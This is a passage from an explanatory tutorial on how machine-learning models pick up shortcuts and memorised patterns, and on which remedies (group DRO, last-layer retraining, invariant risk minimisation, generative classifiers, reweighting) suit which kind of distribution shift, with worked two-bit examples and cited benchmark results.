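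The evidence is less precise than the consistent pattern suggests. For a single model, the difference between the two styles has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, and all the models were given the same pairs, so their results are not independent. The pairs without cues also had longer second sentences. On MNLI itself, the commercial models did not show the expected link between cues and robustness, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not rule out that those models had memorised the dataset.

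With complete sentences, all eight models were right on 93% to 98% of the pairs without cues, so the experiment also doesn't show that they need the cues. A cue can be enough to answer a damaged question even if the model wouldn't depend on it when the question is intact.

Prior knowledge, like a cue in the wording, can let a model answer correctly without the evidence. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passage that contained the evidence. The researchers found no sign of memorised questions or of cues in the wording, so this performance probably came from prior knowledge of biology.

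### Sentence patterns linked to topics

A shortcut can also rely on a cue that is harder to spot than a word like "not". *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. A model that correctly answers "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern. The model may have linked the pattern to questions about countries, or it may have memorised that Paris goes with France.

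Shaib and colleagues distinguish memorisation from shortcuts by changing the words while keeping the pattern, then putting the same names into a pattern from another topic. Memorisation and shortcuts would each produce a different set of scores.

| What the model learned | Original words | Synonyms | Opposite or random words | Another topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt | High | Low | Low | Low |
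| The pair of names | High | High | High | High |
| Words linked to the topic | High | High | Low | Low |
| A pattern linked to the topic | High | High | High | Low |
| The task itself | High | High | Low | High |

The researchers created training data in which each topic had its own sentence pattern, then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on it. The largest model was right 94% of the time with a topic's original pattern and 40% of the time with another topic's pattern. When they replaced key words with their opposites but kept the original pattern, accuracy was still 93%. It fell to 13% with random words, so the pattern alone was not enough.

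This shows that models can learn such a shortcut when the training data strongly encourages it. The evidence from existing models is weaker. In a task about the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms fell from 69% on patterns it was presumed to have trained on to 36% on others. The researchers didn't know which patterns GPT-4o had trained on, so they sorted them by whether the model answered correctly with the original words. A model that gets a question wrong in its original wording will often get it wrong with synonyms too, whatever the reason, so the sorting method itself causes some of the drop.

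OLMo-2-7B, which did train on this task, fell from 85% to 48%. With random words in its own patterns, it was right only 15% of the time, which fits a shortcut based on words better than one based on sentence patterns.

### Shortcuts in reward models

Language models can also pick up shortcuts from the *reward model* used to train them. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70% of the training pairs. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher will match their choice in about 70% of new pairs from the same source, but in none of the pairs where they prefer the shorter answer.

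As with the colour rule, a matched edit can expose this where an ordinary test set would not. If padding an answer with empty sentences raises its score, the reward model is rewarding length. Matched edits can also test for style, for instance by adding headings without changing the content.

### Repeated attempts and close variants

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving each model 544 questions six times each. The questions are easy for most people, such as how many mugs are in a picture. They form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

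The strictest score estimates how often a model would get all four questions right in four attempts each, or 16 attempts in total. If the model was right on $c_j$ of its six attempts at question j, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}.$$

A single mistake in six attempts at one question cuts the family's score from 1 to 1/3. The five best of the 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter score.

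| Model | Single try | All 16 attempts | All 16, if questions failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 59.4% |

The last column assumes that failures on the four questions in a family are independent. Its values are close to the actual scores, so most of the drop comes from small error rates adding up over 16 attempts. The variants were also not much harder than the originals. Among the top 12 models, the share of questions answered correctly four times in a row differed by at most 4.5 points between the two. These results are more encouraging about current models than those in GSM-Symbolic, but the researchers had newly written the originals, so a model could not have memorised those either.

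Asking a model the same question several times helps to identify the cause of the shortfall. About half of it came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. A model that follows a fixed wrong rule should usually fail every time. If it sometimes succeeds, it can find the answer but doesn't do so reliably, which is neither memorisation nor necessarily a shortcut.

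Models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant had 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. The models could share a shortcut, or the variant could be harder in a way the researchers didn't notice. The researchers had people solve only the original questions, so the human results can't show which explanation is right. They kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

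Wrong answers can sometimes suggest that a model has memorised a question. Another model labelled 73% of the wrong answers as mistakes of visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping objects. It labelled another 8% as cases where the tested model answered a more familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, the tested model gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. It had probably learned that answer from the original riddle. Altering a newly invented riddle in the same way would show whether the mistake depends on having memorised the original.

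## Which remedy fits which failure?

A remedy for one failure may do nothing for another, or make it worse. The best-understood remedies are for overfitting, and they are more data from the same source, regularisation and early stopping. A fresh test set doesn't improve the model, but it corrects a score that reuse or leakage has inflated. None of these remedies would fix the colour rule in the two-bit example.

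### What the cures for overfitting do to a shortcut

More data from the same source makes training more likely to pick the wrong rule. In the pooled training data, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75%, but shape is the rule that works in deployment. In a sample of 50 rows, shape will match the label more often than colour by chance roughly one time in ten, and training will then pick shape. With 1,000 rows, that will almost never happen.

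Regularisation doesn't help either. A linear regression on the two bits gives shape a weight of 0.29 and colour 0.60. A penalty on squared weights shrinks both, but colour's weight stays larger at any penalty strength, so the prediction still follows colour whenever the bits disagree. Early stopping doesn't change this. Starting from zero, gradient descent first moves the weights in proportion to each bit's correlation with the label, which is 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour, so colour has the larger weight from the first step. A fresh test set from the training population would again show 15% error.

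### Adding data from the new environment

Data from the environment where colour is usually wrong can change the outcome. If such rows make up a share q of the training data, the colour rule's training error is

$$0.15(1-q)+0.90q=0.15+0.75q.$$

Colour's error rate rises to match shape's 25% when 13.3% of the training data comes from the new environment. Ordinary training produces a model that relies on colour until the share passes that point, so a 5% share would not help. An engineer with 10,000 rows would need to add about 1,540 from the new environment before the model switched to shape.

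Switching to shape lowers the error from 90% to 25% in the new environment but raises it from 15% to 25% where the old pattern still holds. The switch therefore reduces overall error only if more than 13.3% of deployment inputs come from the new environment.

In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to make a difference, because an agent that went for the coin lost no reward in the other levels. A model that stops using colour loses ten points of accuracy on the original training data, and the counterexamples have to outweigh that loss.

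### Reweighting and group DRO

An engineer who can't collect new data can give more weight to the existing rows in which colour predicts the wrong label, which make up 15% of the pooled data. If each of these counts as 1.9 rows, colour's weighted error rises to 25%, the same as shape's, and at higher weights shape is the better rule. At a weight of 5.7, colour is right half the time and carries no information about the label. Above 17, the model would learn to predict the opposite of what colour indicates.

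These weights depend on the label as well as the inputs. Giving more weight to every row where shape and colour disagree would not work, as the analysis of the colour rule's 75-point drop showed.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks, focuses training on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_f \max_g \ \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{loss}(f(X),Y)\mid \text{group } g].$$

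Suppose the rows are split into two groups, one where the colour rule is right and one where it is wrong. The colour rule's worst-group error is then 100%. The shape rule's error is 25% in both groups, and no other rule based on the two bits has a lower worst-group error.

Group DRO needs group labels and a model that hasn't fitted every training example. Sagawa and colleagues found that it failed when they applied it to large networks without other changes. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. With early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty hurt the worst group under ordinary training, but worst-group accuracy was 84.6% when they combined the penalty with group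 DRO.

Group DRO's result also depends on the choice of groups. If the groups are the two training environments, the colour rule's worst error is 20% and the shape rule's is 25%, so group DRO selects the colour rule. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a model that minimises the worst error across training environments also minimises, at least locally, some weighted average of those errors. Here, any weighted average of the colour rule's 10% and 20% errors is below the shape rule's 25%.

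Some methods try to guess the groups instead. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one model, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains a second. This would work in the two-bit example, because the colour rule gets exactly the rows that need more weight wrong. Results on real images are less encouraging. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared several methods without using group labels for training or for choosing settings. Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 32.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training, and 42.1% on the CelebA hair-colour task, compared with 50.5%.

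### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network combines the features that the earlier layers compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed retraining only this layer, using data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

Suppose the earlier layers of a network output the shape bit and the colour bit separately. With ordinary training, the last layer learns

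$$\text{log-odds of label } {+1} = 1.10\times\text{shape}+1.73\times\text{colour}.$$

The layer learns a weight of 1.10 for shape and 0 for colour when trained on data in which colour predicts the correct label half the time. Because the layer has relatively few weights, this balanced dataset can be much smaller than the original.

The data has to be balanced with respect to the cue. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested a version that balanced only the classes, because their comparison allowed no group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.6%, no better than with ordinary training. On CelebA it rose from 50.5% to 68.9%, probably because blond hair is the rarer class and few blond people in the dataset are men, so balancing the classes also weakened the shortcut.

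Retraining the last layer can't supply a core feature that the earlier layers never learned. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) describe a way to check for this problem. They keep the earlier layers fixed and fit a new last layer to labelled data from the new environment. If this layer does badly, the features are inadequate. If it does well, they test whether a single last layer can work in both the old and new environments. If one can, the original training produced the wrong last layer.

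In one study, the main source of error varied with the method, the dataset and even the length of training. Keeping the features fixed and training only the last layer could significantly improve accuracy in new environments, even with the most basic algorithms.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO and balanced retraining usually require someone to name the cue. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with Colored MNIST, only requires training data divided into environments. It looks for a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier w, applied to that representation, is the best possible one in every training environment:

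$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $R_e$ is the risk in environment e. Since this problem is very hard to solve directly, the practical version makes Φ produce the prediction itself and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

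The gradient measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. A predictor that outputs +0.7 or −0.7 according to colour has a positive penalty, because the best size for its outputs is 0.8 in the environment where colour is wrong 10% of the time and 0.6 where it is wrong 20% of the time. The penalty is zero for a predictor that outputs +0.5 or −0.5 according to shape, since 0.5 is the best size in both environments. But the colour predictor still has the lower loss. With half the squared error as the loss, λ must be at least about 24 for the shape predictor to have the lower training objective.

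On Colored MNIST, IRM was right 70.8% of the time in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, compared with 17.1% in the test environment for ordinary training. The network trained on greyscale images did even better, and removing a known cue in this way is simpler than using IRM.

Kamath and colleagues showed that the practical version can also make matters worse. They changed the two-bit example so that shape is wrong only 10% of the time, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table gives each predictor's loss when colour is wrong 90% of the time, and the size of its output, which always has the same sign as the shape bit.

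| Predictor | Output when bits agree | Output when bits disagree | Loss after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM (very large λ) | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Practical IRM's predictor relies on colour more than an ordinarily trained one does, yet its penalty is zero. Its outputs are slightly too large when the bits agree and too small when they disagree. In each training environment, the two errors cancel, so multiplying every output by the same number can't reduce the loss. The original, unrestricted definition of IRM would rule out this predictor because its condition must hold for each output value separately.

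More training environments would not help if colour predicted the wrong label less than 28% of the time in all of them. However, when Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRM did about as well as ordinary training, not worse.

IRM can also be sensitive to sampling error. In an example with three training environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the bits' error rates by at most half a percentage point, about as much as they might vary in a finite sample. With a very large λ, IRM then learned to output 0 for every input.

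Choosing λ is also difficult. Accuracy in the training environments is a poor guide because the shortcut scores best there. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by performance in the test environment, which gave it a large advantage over ordinary training. With randomly chosen settings, IRM still clearly beat ordinary training on the original Colored MNIST. But the network that best met IRM's training objective did worse in the test environment than a predictor that always outputs 0.

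### Do the specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested this on a larger scale with DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO, holding out each environment in turn. They tried the same number of random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

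They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. The table gives average accuracy in the held-out environments.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rows from the training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training environment held out at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
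| Rows from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, probably because of a larger network, careful tuning and *data augmentation*, which randomly alters training images, such as by cropping or recolouring them. IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST, but only when the researchers used the test environment to choose its settings, which is impossible for an environment nobody has seen yet.

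The 52.0% for ordinary training on Colored MNIST is an average of very different results. When the test environment is the one where colour is usually wrong, the two-bit example predicts an accuracy of about 10%. When the test environment is one of the other two, the environment where colour is usually wrong makes up half of the training data. That is far more than the 13.3% needed for the model to switch to shape, so the predicted accuracy is 75%. The three predictions average 53%.

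Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as a way to remove features. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on colour can randomly recolour the training images so that colour no longer predicts the label. This requires only a way to edit the cue without damaging the core feature.

### Does the answer depend on the kind of shift?

DomainBed may have been a poor test of methods designed to remove shortcuts. In six of its seven datasets, the environments differ mainly in what the images look like, for example photographs and cartoons of the same objects. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, call this *diversity shift*: some features occur in only one of the two populations. In *correlation shift*, features occur in both populations but have a different relation to the label. If p and q are the training and test distributions, they measure the correlation shift of the shared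 features z as

$$\frac12\int\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

For the colour bit in the two-bit example this is 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the diversity shift is zero.

One study compared 16 methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. One of the datasets, NICO, contains photographs of animals and vehicles in different settings.

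| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four with diversity shift | 70.5% | 70.3% | 68.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 29.9% | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| CelebA (modified) | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| NICO | 72.1% | 73.3% | 71.0% |

Group DRO barely helped on Colored MNIST, probably because it used the environments as its groups, which favours colour in the two-bit example too.

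Ye and colleagues conclude that most methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. IRM averages ten points higher than ordinary training over the three correlation-shift datasets, but without Colored MNIST the two are practically equal. The researchers also used the test environment to choose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA. Their results show that a tie on DomainBed is weak evidence about shortcuts, but not that IRM removes shortcuts from ordinary photographs.

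Theory supports the distinction between kinds of shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that under covariate shift, ordinary training and invariant risk minimization (IRM) approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. When a feature is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ordinary training can keep relying on that feature even with unlimited data, while IRM can get close to the invariant predictor. But for linear models, the proof requires the number of environments to grow with the number of input features.

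The paper's experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST fit this result. IRM and ordinary training did about equally well under covariate shift, and IRM did better on the other three versions. But when a hidden cause linked colour to the label, IRM still had an error of 45%, compared with about 70% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing.

### Invariant training for text

More recent results on text are more favourable to IRM. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created the shortcut in three ways on each dataset: the label determined the shortcut, a hidden cause affected both the shortcut and the label, or biased selection linked them. The bond between shortcut and label varied in strength across the two training environments and reversed in the test environment.

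IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on new data from the training environments. This is the same kind of loss as the ten points lost by not using colour.

Another experiment used a natural correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. A person's gender matched the stereotype for their profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test environment. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRM. The benefit was larger for similar professions, where the rest of the text gave fewer clues. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, still slightly worse than guessing.

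A third test added actors' names to film reviews, and the names usually matched the review's sentiment. Raising λ from 10 to 100 made the model less sensitive to misleading names but lowered its overall accuracy from 74.5% to 70.4%. Ordinary training reached 73.9%. Names may carry some real information about sentiment, so removing their influence completely isn't necessarily an improvement.

Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately built environments in which the shortcut varied. An earlier study they cite found little benefit from IRM when the environments were the existing genres of MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. If the shortcut is equally strong in every environment, IRM can't detect it. Grunenwald's team also trained only a last layer on top of a fixed language model, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning a whole model.

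### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A *generative classifier* learns what inputs from each class look like, then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak classified images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They added noise to each image and chose the class for which the model removed that noise most accurately. For text, they trained a language model on passages that each began with a label, then classified a passage by choosing the label that made it most probable.

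A classifier trained only to predict the label can stop improving once a few spurious features predict most training examples. A generative model has to model the whole input, so it also keeps learning about the core features. The table compares the two approaches using models trained from scratch without group labels. "Shifted accuracy" means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and the comments, accuracy at a new hospital for the tissue slides, and worst-region accuracy in later years for the satellite images.

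| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, standard classifier | Ordinary accuracy, generative | Shifted accuracy, standard classifier | Shifted accuracy, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

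The image models differed greatly in size, but larger standard classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. On the online comments, a standard classifier with the same architecture as the generative one had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, so the gap there came from the training objective. The baselines are low because the networks had no pretraining. Group DRO's 84.6% on Waterbirds came from a pretrained network, so these results don't show which method is better.

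A generative classifier would not solve the two-bit example. If it learns the exact probabilities of both bits for each label, Bayes' rule gives the same predictions as ordinary training, and those predictions follow colour whenever the bits disagree. The method can help when the core feature is enough to predict the label but ordinary training produces a model that relies on a shortcut.

Li, Kumar and Pathak found something similar in simulations with a simple linear version of each method. The generative version ignored the spurious feature when the core feature was very reliable. When they made the core feature four times as noisy, the generative version did worse than the standard classifier on both ordinary and shifted data. They also say that classifying images with diffusion models takes too much computation to be practical.

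### When the population changes

Accuracy can fall even when the model hasn't learned a shortcut, and then these methods are often unnecessary. Under covariate shift, the standard remedy is to weight each training example by how much more common its input is in deployment, q(x)/p(x). If hard green papayas make up 20% of the training data but 60% of deployment, each gets a weight of 3 and every other papaya a weight of 0.5. Calculating these weights requires unlabelled inputs from deployment. Weighting also makes estimates noisier, so in this example 1,000 weighted rows give only about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones.

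Reweighting the training examples helps if the model is too simple to do well on every kind of input, because the weights determine which inputs it gets wrong. A flexible model with plenty of data already makes the best prediction for each input, and reweighting doesn't change what that prediction is. Reweighting also can't help with inputs that never occur in training, so the engineer has to collect and label examples of them.

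Under label shift, an engineer who can estimate the new class proportions can correct the predicted probabilities without retraining the model. In the flu example, when a tenth of patients have flu, the odds that a coughing patient has it are 4 to 9. If half of patients have flu, the odds before considering symptoms are nine times as high. Multiplying the coughing patient's odds by nine gives 4 to 1, the 80% calculated earlier.

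Under concept shift, the old labels are wrong for some inputs, and weighting the inputs can't correct them. An engineer should first check for a changed measurement or a missing variable. Fixing either may restore accuracy without new labels, as adding education did for the employment model. If the relation between input and answer really has changed, the model needs labels from the new population.

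Those labels can make a spurious feature useful again. In the two-bit deployment population, a model that follows colour in reverse is wrong only 10% of the time, compared with 25% for the shape rule. An engineer who expects this population to last should retrain on it instead of looking for an invariant predictor. But if the old pattern returned, the retrained model would be wrong about 85% of the time.

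### Choosing among equally accurate models

Underspecification is often easier to fix, because a better rule may be just as accurate on ordinary data. An engineer can remove an unnecessary input, as with the timestamps in the kidney-injury model, or add training examples in which the possible rules give different answers, as with the moved coins. An engineer who knows some property of the right answer from outside the data, such as how long an infection lasts, can build that into the model.

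Another option is to train several copies and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This helps only as much as the copies differ. The best of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 would typically be only about 5 points better than average on pixelated images, a small part of the accuracy they all lost to pixelation. The final evaluation needs fresh stress-test data, since choosing the best of many copies inflates its score on the test used to choose it.

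### When no stable feature exists

If the colour bit were the model's sole input, the only invariant predictor would ignore it. No training method can extract a stable relation that the data doesn't contain. In that case, the engineer has to measure something new or restrict where people use the model.

The model's use has to be restricted by environment rather than by its confidence. If it uses both bits but answers only when they agree, which is when it is most confident, its error is 5.6% in the training population but 75% in deployment. A restriction by environment could, for example, allow the model only in hospitals where a labelled sample shows that the old pattern still holds. Colour remains the more accurate guide in those hospitals.

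### From symptom to remedy

The table matches common findings to their likely causes. A model can have several of these problems at once and may then need several remedies.

| What the engineer observes | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error is much higher on new rows from the same source, and the gap shrinks with more data | Overfitting | More data from the same source, regularisation or early stopping |
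| The score drops on a fresh or properly separated test set from the same source | Reuse of the test set, or leakage | Correct the split, and use an untouched test set for the final score |
| The model fails when a cue points to the wrong label, and ignoring the cue lowers ordinary accuracy | A shortcut that the training population rewards | Remove or randomise the cue, balance the data, or use group DRO; try IRM if the cue's reliability varies between environments |
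| The model fits every group in training but fails on new examples from a small group | A shortcut with memorised exceptions | Group DRO with strong regularisation, or more examples from that group |
| Retrained copies score alike on the ordinary test but differ on a stress test | Underspecification | Add examples that separate the possible rules, add a constraint, or select copies by stress test |
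| The mix of inputs has changed, but error on each kind of input has not | Covariate shift | Reweight the training data, or collect examples of rare inputs |
| Class proportions have changed, but each class looks the same | Label shift | Adjust the predicted probabilities |
| The same recorded inputs now go with different answers | Concept shift, a missing variable or a change in measurement | Check the measurements, add the variable, or retrain on new labels |
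| No available feature keeps its relation to the answer | No stable basis for prediction | Measure something new, or use the model only where labelled checks support it |
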